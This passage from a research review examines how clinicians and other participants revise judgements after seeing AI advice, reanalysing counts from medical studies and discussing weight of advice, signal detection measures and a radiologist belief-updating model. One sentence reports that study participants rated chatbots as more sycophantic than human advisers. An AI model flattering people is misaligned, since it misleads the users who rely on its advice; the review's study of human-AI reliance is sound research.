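In the other five, cardiologists and trainees read heart traces (ECGs), orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, and 274 clinicians from across Europe shared three endoscopy tasks. These tasks were to judge possible bleeding in short videos, to look for inflamed areas in recordings from a swallowed capsule, and to rate how active a patient's ulcerative colitis was.

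Campagner and colleagues give the number of readings for each combination of first answer, AI answer and final answer. The last three columns are calculated from these counts because the paper does not report RAIR, RSR or realized shares. The shares include cases in which the clinician changed an answer that the AI had confirmed.

| Data set | AI | Accuracy of human / AI / team | Only AI right | Only human right | RAIR | RSR | Realized share |
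|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76 / 80 / 77% | 284 | 223 | 16% | 91% | −21% |
| ECG | simulated | 59 / 70 / 66% | 173 | 83 | 41% | 86% | −36% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | simulated | 73 / 83 / 78% | 1,025 | 485 | 37% | 85% | −59% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | simulated | 78 / 81 / 80% | 534 | 397 | 34% | 85% | −5% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | simulated | 83 / 80 / 84% | 519 | 635 | 34% | 78% | 13% |
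| Spinal X-ray | real | 79 / 78 / 88% | 47 | 50 | 81% | 90% | 57% |
| Endoscopy, bowel growths | real | 77 / 73 / 80% | 1,078 | 1,494 | 77% | 64% | 33% |

The team did better than the clinicians alone in all seven, but worse than the AI alone in four. Overall, the teams made a net gain of 71 correct readings out of an available 2,832, or about 3%. That total depends heavily on the bowel growths, which contributed a gain of 359. The median share of the available gain captured across the seven was −5%.

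### Do the counts match the original studies?

Some of the totals do not match the stated numbers of readers and cases:

| Data set | Readers × cases | Readings expected | Readings counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel growths | 21 × 504 | 10,584 | 10,580 |
| Knee MRI | 12 × 120 | 1,440 | 1,548 |
| ECG | 21 × 20 | 420 | 840 |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 × 12 | 84 | 288 |

Four missing readings out of more than 10,000 are too few to matter. The X-ray total of 288 is harder to explain because it isn't a multiple of seven. The available gain in the X-ray task was only 47 readings, so the 57% share captured is the least secure of the positive results. The three endoscopy tasks had 30 cases each, so their totals would be multiples of 30 if every participant in a task had judged every case, but none of them is (5,149, 4,480 and 4,336). Campagner and colleagues don't state how many of the 274 clinicians did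 each task.

The ECG and MRI data come from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). In the ECG study, 21 readers gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They could then revise it once after seeing the AI's diagnosis and again after seeing an explanation, which may be why the count is exactly double. But the data cannot simply list every case twice with the same first answer, because two of the groups have an odd number of readings (173 and 83). If many cases appear twice, the ECG share rests on about half as much evidence as the table suggests.

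The number of radiologists in the MRI study is uncertain. The 2023 paper reports 12, but *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, reports 14 for the same study, and neither number yields 1,548 readings. Weighting the 2023 figures by the numbers of more and less experienced radiologists gives an accuracy of about 80% before the AI's advice and 81% after it, compared with 76% and 77% in the newer counts. With the AI at 80%, the team would have been slightly more accurate on the 2023 figures than either the radiologists or the AI alone, so even the sign of the −21% is in doubt. The low RAIR is more believable, because Cabitza and colleagues also concluded that the radiologists relied too little on the AI.

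Another weakness is that most of the data sets may contain few distinct AI errors. If the simulated AI gave every clinician the same answers, it was wrong on only five or six of the 30 cases in each endoscopy task, and on six of the 20 heart traces. Hundreds of readings in the column "only human right" would then come from a handful of cases. The available gain and the RSR could have been quite different if the researchers had placed the AI's errors on harder or easier cases.

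### Why four of the teams fell behind the AI

In the four data sets with a negative share, the AI alone outperformed the clinicians alone, but the clinicians rejected most of its useful advice. Their RAIR ranged from 16% to 41%, while their RSR was between 85% and 91%. Across the four data sets, they rejected 1,339 correct AI answers when their own answer was wrong, and abandoned 169 correct answers of their own when the AI was wrong.

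Participants could to some extent tell good advice from bad, since in each case they switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. But they didn't switch often enough. They were right between 69% and 86% of the time when they adopted the AI's answer, but only between 39% and 49% of the time when they kept their own answer against the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In their view, the clinicians failed to identify the cases where the AI was wrong. They warn that relying too much on an AI gives people fewer opportunities to correct it, and they recommend designs that keep people using their own judgement.

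This reading relies more on the name of one of their conditions, Human Correction, than on the counts. The condition requires people to overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly, and it failed in all four data sets. It can fail because people correct too few of the AI's errors or because they reject too many of its right answers. Here the clinicians rejected too many right answers.

If the clinicians had never given up a right answer, the four shares would have been −11% for the knee scans, −22% for the heart traces, −44% for bleeding and 10% for inflammation. Only one of the four teams would have captured any of the possible gain. Suppose instead that they had accepted 80% of the right answers that only the AI had, about the same proportion as the orthopaedists did, and that nothing else had changed. The shares would have been 61%, 45%, 32% and 56%. These second figures are too optimistic,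 because people who accept more good advice usually accept more bad advice too, but the comparison still shows that the losses came mainly from rejecting the AI's right answers.

The idea of a trap still has some support. The two largest losses occurred where the AI led by more than 10 points, and the smaller ones where it led by 3 or 4. But this pattern could occur even if the AI's strength discouraged no one. The formula for the realized share implies that rejecting the AI's right answers at a given rate causes a larger loss the further the AI is ahead.

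A comparison of two of the endoscopy tasks supports this simpler account. For inflammation and for colitis, the clinicians accepted the same proportion of the AI's useful corrections, 34%. They were somewhat worse at holding on to their own right answers for colitis, with an RSR of 78% against 85%. Yet the colitis team has a realized share of 13% and the inflammation team one of −5%. The main difference is that the clinicians were better than the AI at rating colitis and worse than it at finding inflammation. Leaning towards one's own answer is a good habit in the first situation and a bad one in the second. (Just over half of the colitis team's gain came from cases in which the clinician dropped an answer that the AI shared, but without these the share would still be positive, at 6%.)

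This may also explain part of the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. If people mostly keep their own answers, the team's accuracy stays near the human's. A modest number of good switches to the AI's answer then lifts the team above both members when the human is the better one, but leaves it below the AI when the AI is better. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging advice. This fits the X-rays and the bowel growths, where clinicians separated right advice from wrong more sharply than in any of the four failures. It does not fit colitis, where the clinicians were the better member but separated right advice from wrong less well than in three of the four failures.

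The X-ray and bowel growth data sets are also the only two that used a real AI. A real AI may make mistakes that an expert can recognize, for example on blurred or unusual images, whereas a simulated one makes mistakes wherever the researchers choose. But both real systems were less accurate than the clinicians, so the effect of using a real AI can't be separated from the effect of using a weaker one.

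A stronger AI doesn't always lead to a loss, either. Hemmer and colleagues' participants were also less accurate than the AI on their own, but with its help all four groups were more accurate than it on average. One possible reason is the wording of the task. Hemmer and colleagues asked people to adjust the AI's answer, so they started from it, while the clinicians started from their own diagnosis and decided whether to change it.

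The ECG study offers some evidence that it matters when people see the AI's answer. Cabitza and colleagues randomly assigned 21 readers to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 23 to see the AI's diagnosis together with the heart trace from the start. Readers who answered first were finally 63% to 69% correct, depending on their experience and on whether they had seen an explanation. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start scored 82% or 83%, well above the AI's 70%.

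That is above the 80% best-of-both ceiling implied by the first group's counts. Either these readers solved cases that neither they nor the AI would have solved alone, or the two groups differed despite random assignment, which is possible with so few people. In the knee MRI study, where the same radiologists worked in both orders, seeing the AI's answer first raised accuracy by only about three points, from 81% to 84%. All seven clinical shares come from people who answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the shares may be too low.

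## How do people change their answers after seeing AI advice?

In four of the seven medical data sets, the clinicians fell behind the AI mainly because they kept their wrong answers after seeing the AI's correct ones. To find out why people do this, researchers vary what participants know about the AI, the case or themselves, and measure how much they change their answers. Researchers mostly use three measures of this change.

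### Measuring how far people move

The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Suppose someone judges 20 cases and initially agrees with the AI on 10. After seeing its advice, they keep those 10 answers and switch to the AI's answer on 4 of the other 10. Their agreement fraction is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and their switch fraction is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If they had ignored the AI, their agreement fraction would still have been 50%.

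For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone values a house at $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and settles on $240,000, the weight they gave the advice is 40,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.4. The formula is unstable when the two estimates are very close, because a tiny adjustment then produces a large weight. Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this makes people look slightly more receptive than they are.

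Psychologists first used this measure to study advice between people. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees another person's estimate, and then revises their own. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people give their own estimate more weight than the adviser's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two common explanations. People may stay too close to their first estimate, or they may favour it because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal reviewed this research in 2006, and Bailey and colleagues built on their framework when they pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants.

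People gave the advice an average weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.32 when the experimenters' description suggested a poor adviser, 0.37 when the description was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested a good one. The true average may be somewhat lower, because some results showing little use of advice appear to have gone unpublished.

The usual standard is a weight of 0.5, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates cancels part of the error in each. If each estimate has an average squared error of 1 and neither is systematically too high or too low, giving the advice a weight of w leaves an average squared error of w² + (1 − w)². That is 0.50 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.52 for a weight of 0.39, so people who always moved 39% of the way toward the advice would lose very little accuracy.

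With a better adviser, people would lose a lot of accuracy. If the adviser's squared error is only 0.25, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.20. A weight of 0.39 leaves 0.41, and even 0.48 leaves 0.33. Both are worse than copying the advice, which leaves 0.25.

The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. A weight of 0.39 might come from people who always move 39% of the way towards the advice, or from people who adopt it outright 39% of the time and otherwise ignore it. If their own estimate and the advice are equally good and they cannot tell which is closer, choosing between them does not improve accuracy on average. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that people tended to choose one estimate rather than average the two, and that most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

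### Equal switching, unequal results

A diagnosis or a yes-or-no judgement usually leaves no room for averaging, so the result depends on which cases people switch on. Imagine 100 disagreements in which the AI is right 60 times and the person 40 times. One person switches mainly where the AI is right:

| | Switches to the AI | Keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 36 | 24 |
| Person right | 4 | 36 |

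This person ends up with 72 right answers, 36 from switching and 36 from not switching. Another person switches equally often whether or not the AI is right:

| | Switches to the AI | Keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 24 | 36 |
| Person right | 16 | 24 |

The second person gets only 48 right. The AI alone would have got 60 right, so the first person has a realized share of 30% and the second has −30%, even though both have a switch fraction of 40%. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Each measure appears in 8 of the 22 papers they reviewed.

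Something similar happened in an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*. They gave 249 online participants difficult logic questions with four possible answers. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer, which was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers grouped them by whether this estimate was too low, accurate or too high:

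| Own estimate of score | Switch fraction | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% | 27% | 27% |

The first two groups switched about equally often, but their accuracy differed by 11 points. When they disagreed with the AI, the groups differed mostly in RSR, the rate at which people keep a right answer against wrong advice. That rate is imprecise here because each person saw only two wrong AI answers.

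### Do people switch more often when the AI is right?

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten data sets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

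When the AI and the people disagreed, the AI was right more often (21% of all cases, against 13%). These figures imply that people switched to the AI's answer in about 29% of disagreements. Out of every 100 cases, they would end up right on about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, compared with 13 if they never switched and 21 if they always did. They chose when to switch better than chance, but would still have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

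Berger and colleagues separate two possible causes with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. *Discrimination* is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and *response bias* is how reluctant they are to accept advice in general:

discrimination = z(switching rate when the AI is right) − z(switching rate when the AI is wrong)

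response bias = −½ × the sum of the same two z values

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination of about 0.4 and a response bias of about 0.6. Zero discrimination would mean people can't tell good advice from bad, and zero bias would mean they have no general reluctance.

The two causes have different remedies. In one data set on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people would have gained a lot just by accepting more of its advice. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and they showed little general reluctance to accept its advice, so only getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice could have helped them much.

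These rates are approximate because, for four of the ten data sets, the researchers had to infer switching by comparing people who saw advice with a separate group who did not. Switching also varies a lot between tasks. Participants switched in 45% of disagreements over both rounds of the logic experiment, and in 43% in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025).

Sometimes people respond about equally to good and bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One version of the AI named treatment plans to avoid. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of participants choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The size of the shift did not differ reliably between good and bad advice, but the study had only three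 cases of each and could have missed a real difference. Participants who received bad advice also often chose a plan close to one the AI had mentioned, and these neighbouring plans were more often optimal than the remaining ones. A switch fraction would miss this because it counts only switches to the AI's exact answer.

### What happens when people know how accurate the AI is?

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran an early large experiment on this question. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Everyone saw the same 40 cases and the same predictions from a model. Some people learned nothing about the model's accuracy beforehand, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. After 20 cases, they learned their own score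 and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

In one experiment, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher. This effect shrank but did not disappear once they had seen the model's actual score. A bonus of 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still mattered after people had seen the model score 100%, but hardly at all after they had seen it score 55%. A third experiment confirmed that the observed score affected trust regardless of the stated accuracy.

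Because the predictions were identical, a higher stated accuracy did not help people pick out the right ones. It only made them more willing to follow the model. Understanding the stated accuracy may not help much either. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily lead to better reliance or team performance.

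A confidence score for each prediction could help people decide when to follow the AI, since it differs from case to case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this by asking people to use facts such as age, education and job to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People followed the AI more when it displayed high confidence, as they should, but the team did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the participants had too little knowledge that the AI lacked. If people are guessing on the same cases where the AI's confidence is low, seeing the low score does not give them a better answer.

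*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that when people saw a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and its confidence in each prediction, the two kinds of accuracy generally had a larger effect on their willingness to follow the model than confidence did. People therefore seem to rely most on the information that is least useful for deciding which individual predictions to follow.

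### Does people's own confidence guide them well?

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. In their experiment, overestimators changed their answer in only 32% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, compared with 50% and 53% in the other groups.

Participants who overestimated their scores did switch to the AI's answer less often, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that overestimation caused the low switching. The researchers measured overestimation after the advice, as a participant's estimated score minus their actual score. Since the AI was right on most questions, anyone who rejected its advice would tend to score lower, which would increase their measured overestimation even if their estimate stayed the same. Low switching could therefore produce overestimation as well as result from it. Measuring confidence before the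 advice would avoid this problem.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, used such a measure. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction most dots seemed to be moving, and rated how likely they were to be right. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence rating and gave a final answer. In the first of two experiments, 46 people did this 54 times with each of seven advisers and were told the correct direction each time. The researchers based the advisers on each participant's own earlier performance. One adviser was about 20 points more accurate than the participant, and another was equally accurate but more confident.

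Participants moved further towards the adviser's answer when it was more confident than they were, and more so when its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. But they responded to these differences in confidence only about 70% as strongly as a statistical model that computed the best possible answer from the information available to them. They gave too much weight to their own confidence compared with the adviser's. They also gave extra weight to advisers that were confident on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

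The average weight of advice was 0.36, but about 0.5 would have been right because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Participants still improved, from 42% right before advice to 51% after it. With the most accurate adviser, they improved by 16 percentage points but finished 6 points below the adviser and 12 below the best possible score. With the least accurate adviser, they finished within about a point of the best possible score, mostly because there was little to gain. Participants adjusted their weights for differences in accuracy only about a third as much as they should have under the model.

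In the second experiment, participants made the same errors even after the researchers told them how accurate and how confident they and each adviser were, so ignorance of this information was not the main cause. People varied a great deal in how well they used advice, and this was related to how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* also found that people discount advice most when they are confident in their first answer and have little trust in the advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people were 18% less likely to switch answers for each doubling of the time they spent on their first answer. People may take longer because they are working out a good answer or because the case is hard, so this doesn't show whether their reluctance to switch was justified.

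### What do feedback and visible errors do?

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015 for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human forecasters. Later experiments show a milder response, in which a single visible error is not enough to stop people from switching to the algorithm's answer.

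The participants who judged dots saw their advisers make hundreds of errors, since an average adviser was right less than half the time. They still gave the advice a weight of 0.36, and more when the adviser was better. The speed-dating participants also responded to the model's overall record. An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that people compared their own score with the model's and trusted the model more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A disappointing record may therefore reduce people's trust in an AI that is still more accurate than they are.

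He and colleagues tested the effect of feedback. Between two rounds of six questions, some participants answered four more and saw the right answers, with explanations of why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI was wrong on two of the four. Participants' estimates of their own scores became more accurate. The average score of those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average for those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

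He and colleagues suggest that the feedback made this second group overconfident or averse to the AI. But the group's switch fraction barely changed (47% before, 48% after), which does not fit well with a new aversion. Luck is a simpler explanation. The researchers classed people as underestimators partly because they scored well in the first round, and people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average next time. Accuracy did not differ reliably between everyone who received feedback and everyone who did not.

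People can also become less willing to switch as they see more AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts whose first answers were wrong accepted less of the AI's advice over time when it advised them continuously. Their acceptance declined less when the AI sometimes withheld its advice.

### What makes advice persuasive?

People switch their answers much more often when AI advisers agree with one another. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied people who received advice from several AIs at once. Across three tasks, participants switched in 65% to 88% of disagreements when the AIs were unanimous, but in only 21% to 30% when the AIs were most divided. Giving weight to agreement is reasonable if the AIs make independent errors, because agreement is then evidence that they are right, but it is weaker evidence than it seems if they share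 their errors.

People respond to agreement between an AI's estimates even when agreement doesn't make them more likely to be right. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was equally accurate whether or not its photograph-based and specification-based estimates agreed. But participants overrode its wrong advice in 31% of cases when the two estimates agreed and 47% when they conflicted.

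When the two estimates agreed, showing them separately led participants to follow correct advice more often (80% instead of 71%) but override wrong advice less often (25% instead of 37.5%). Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, although participants were slightly worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

Explanations can also persuade people to change their answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a bar chart showing which factors had mattered raised the odds of switching almost fivefold compared with no explanation, and a written description raised them more than sixfold. The written description had less effect on people who already knew AI well.

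Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models' fluent, confident prose can lead users to mistake polish for reliability. But persuasive advice doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

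*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice from ChatGPT influenced people's judgments of moral dilemmas even when it came without reasons. Donations and moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so these studies show when people change their answers but not whether they should. They also show that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

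### Too little switching and too much

The same people can wrongly keep their own answer in some cases and wrongly switch to the AI's in others. Which error lowers accuracy more depends largely on whether the person or the AI is more often right when they disagree. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues combined, people wrongly kept their own answer in about 14 of every 100 cases and wrongly switched in about 3. Wrong switches were more common among the endoscopists who judged bowel growths. They wrongly adopted the AI's answer 540 times and wrongly kept their own 251 times, according to counts from Campagner and colleagues.

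| Situation | What people did | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 62% of disagreements (Berger and colleagues) | Switched in about 29% | Too little switching |
| Adviser about 20 points more accurate (Zonca and colleagues) | Gave it a weight below 0.5 | Too little weight |
| AI right in 42% of disagreements (bowel growths) | Switched in 53% | Too much switching |
| Adviser more confident but no more accurate (Zonca and colleagues) | Gave it extra weight | Too much weight |
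| Parts of the AI's advice agree, which means nothing (Mishra and colleagues) | Overrode fewer wrong answers | Too much acceptance of wrong advice |

The bowel-growth result depends partly on how researchers score uncertain diagnoses. Berger and colleagues count every uncertain diagnosis as wrong and put the AI's accuracy at 79%, compared with 73% in the other counts, so it is less clear that the endoscopists were more accurate than the AI.

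## Why did accurate AI predictions not improve radiologists' readings?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues; first version 2023, current version August 2026) found that radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did not become more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The researchers asked radiologists for probabilities because yes-or-no answers can show whether AI advice changed an answer, but not how much weight people gave the advice.

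Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by radiologists: giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (*underweighting the AI*), and treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own (*signal dependence neglect*). The evidence overlapped because the radiologist and the AI examined the same X-ray.

### The experiment

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a healthcare group in Vietnam. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before.

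The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several possible findings. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, such as a note from the referring doctor, vital signs and laboratory results. This history can change the diagnosis. For example, a white patch in the lung often comes from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

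Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which gave four conditions. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air fills part of the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest).

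The experiment had three designs:

| | Radiologists | Readings each | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition |
| Design 2 | 33 | 240 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| Design 3 | 35 | 100 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

In design 1, no radiologist read the same patient twice, so memory could not affect the results. But estimating how a radiologist weighs the AI's evidence requires that radiologist's readings of the same patient with and without the AI, which designs 2 and 3 provide. The two-week breaks in design 2 seem to have kept memory of the AI's predictions from influencing later readings, since radiologists moved towards a prediction when they could see it but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

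Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience. The specialists read all 324 cases with the X-ray and the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

### The average results

Agarwal and colleagues compare the AI with the radiologists by *AUC* (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability of a finding to a randomly chosen patient who has it than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order matters, so a reader whose probabilities are all too high can still have a perfect AUC.

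The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An optimal combination of the radiologists' unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions had an AUC of 0.88, better than 86% of them. The researchers estimated this combination by fitting a formula to the specialists' verdicts after the fact. Combining the two could have helped a typical radiologist a lot but would have added little to the AI alone.

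The researchers measured the effect of assistance using a reader's error, the gap between the probability the reader gave for a finding and the correct answer. A reader who says 20% has an error of 0.20 if the finding is absent and 0.80 if it is present. Agarwal (2022), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, had registered this error in advance as a main outcome, along with wrong recommendations about treatment or follow-up.

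| | With X-ray only | Effect of adding AI | Effect of adding clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Deviation from the correct answer | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

The radiologists responded to the AI, since their probabilities moved almost a fifth closer to its predictions, but their average deviation hardly changed. The estimate is precise enough to suggest that an improvement of more than about 0.005, or 2% of the starting deviation, is unlikely. Clinical history reduced the deviation by 4%, so the radiologists could benefit from some kinds of extra information.

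Open distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The average combines gains in accuracy on some predictions with losses on others. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability close to zero, but less accurate and more likely to make wrong recommendations when the probability was in the middle of the range. Few patients had AI predictions above 80%, so the effect there is uncertain.

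Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's reading without the AI. Assistance improved the readings of radiologists who had been uncertain and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

This second comparison is less convincing because people's answers vary between readings. Someone who says 2% on one occasion will tend to say a little more on another, with or without an AI. Since most findings were absent, this increase alone would make the second reading look worse. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction for a given X-ray does not change.

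The deviation is also an imperfect measure, because it can rise when a reader correctly changes their mind. Suppose a reader says 5%, sees the AI's prediction, and correctly concludes that the chance is 30%. Across many such cases, the average deviation would be 0.32 if the reader had stayed at 5%, but 0.42 after the correct change. A rise in the deviation therefore does not by itself prove that anyone made a mistake. Wrong recommendations show the same pattern, however, and are further evidence of mistakes. The researchers also calculated that if the radiologists had underweighted the AI but otherwise used its evidence correctly, their deviation would have fallen at every level of AI prediction.

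### How the belief model works

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues adapted economist David Grether's 1980 model of how people revise a probability estimate when they see new evidence.

The model uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the AI is to give a particular prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to use the evidence is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio.

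Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into an addition, which makes it easy to give each part a weight:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the reader's own. If both are 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, the reader combines the evidence perfectly. Agarwal and colleagues call it "automation neglect" when b is smaller than d, so the reader underweights the AI, and "automation bias" when b is larger than d, so the reader overweights it.

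The likelihood ratio also has to account for what the radiologist already knows. If the radiologist and the AI both base their assessments on the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's prediction adds less information than it would if the radiologist had not seen the shadow. The correct ratio is therefore the one for patients who look the same to this radiologist, but a radiologist with signal dependence neglect uses the ratio for patients in general.

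Estimating the correct ratio is difficult because nobody can observe everything a radiologist notices. Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologist's unaided probabilities as a stand-in for this information. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from these probabilities and the AI's predictions. This approach works only if the unaided probabilities capture everything relevant that the radiologist and the AI both saw. Because a single reading is noisy, they also used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct the estimates.

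They then tested three versions of the model on 11,420 pairs of judgements. In each pair, the same radiologist assessed the same patient's case once with the AI and once without it. A lower misfit score means the version fits the data better.

| How the radiologist is assumed to treat the AI's evidence | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allowing for overlap on the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
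| Allowing for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first version fits far better than the others, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists make both mistakes. They ignore the overlap and give the AI's evidence much less weight than their own (b = 0.26, d = 0.88). The researchers had not registered this model in advance, but it also fits best when they include every finding for which the AI gave a prediction, and when they use another statistical method.

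### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist estimates from an X-ray that there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 0.25. Taken alone, the AI's prediction multiplies the odds by 4.

If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the correct odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%. A radiologist who behaves like the preferred model adjusts in the right direction but too little, reaching odds of 0.25^0.88 × 4^0.26, which is about 0.42, or a probability of 30%.

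Now suppose the two sources overlap so much that the correct multiplier is only 0.8. The correct odds are then 0.2, a probability of about 17%, which is slightly below the starting point of 20%. The modelled radiologist ignores the overlap, still treats the evidence as multiplying the odds by 4, and still says 30%, which is further from the correct answer than the starting point was.

The same prediction can be evidence for a finding in general but evidence against it for a particular patient. Suppose that 15% of all patients have the finding and the AI gives this patient 41%, which multiplies the odds by about 4. But the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious patch. If the AI usually gives more than 41% when such a patch turns out to be disease, then 41% is mildly reassuring.

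When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own probability estimates on average, although optimal updating would have lowered them. A model in which radiologists only underweight the AI's prediction does not reproduce this pattern.

Radiologists could also make a similar-looking mistake by trusting AI probabilities that are too high. In design 1, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, while the specialists found airspace opacity in about 16% of patients and cardiomediastinal abnormality in 13%. The average may cover more findings than these two, but if it doesn't, the AI's probabilities were about twice as high as they should have been. A radiologist who took a displayed 40% at face value might then revise upwards without giving any thought to overlap.

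### Why ignoring overlap can do harm

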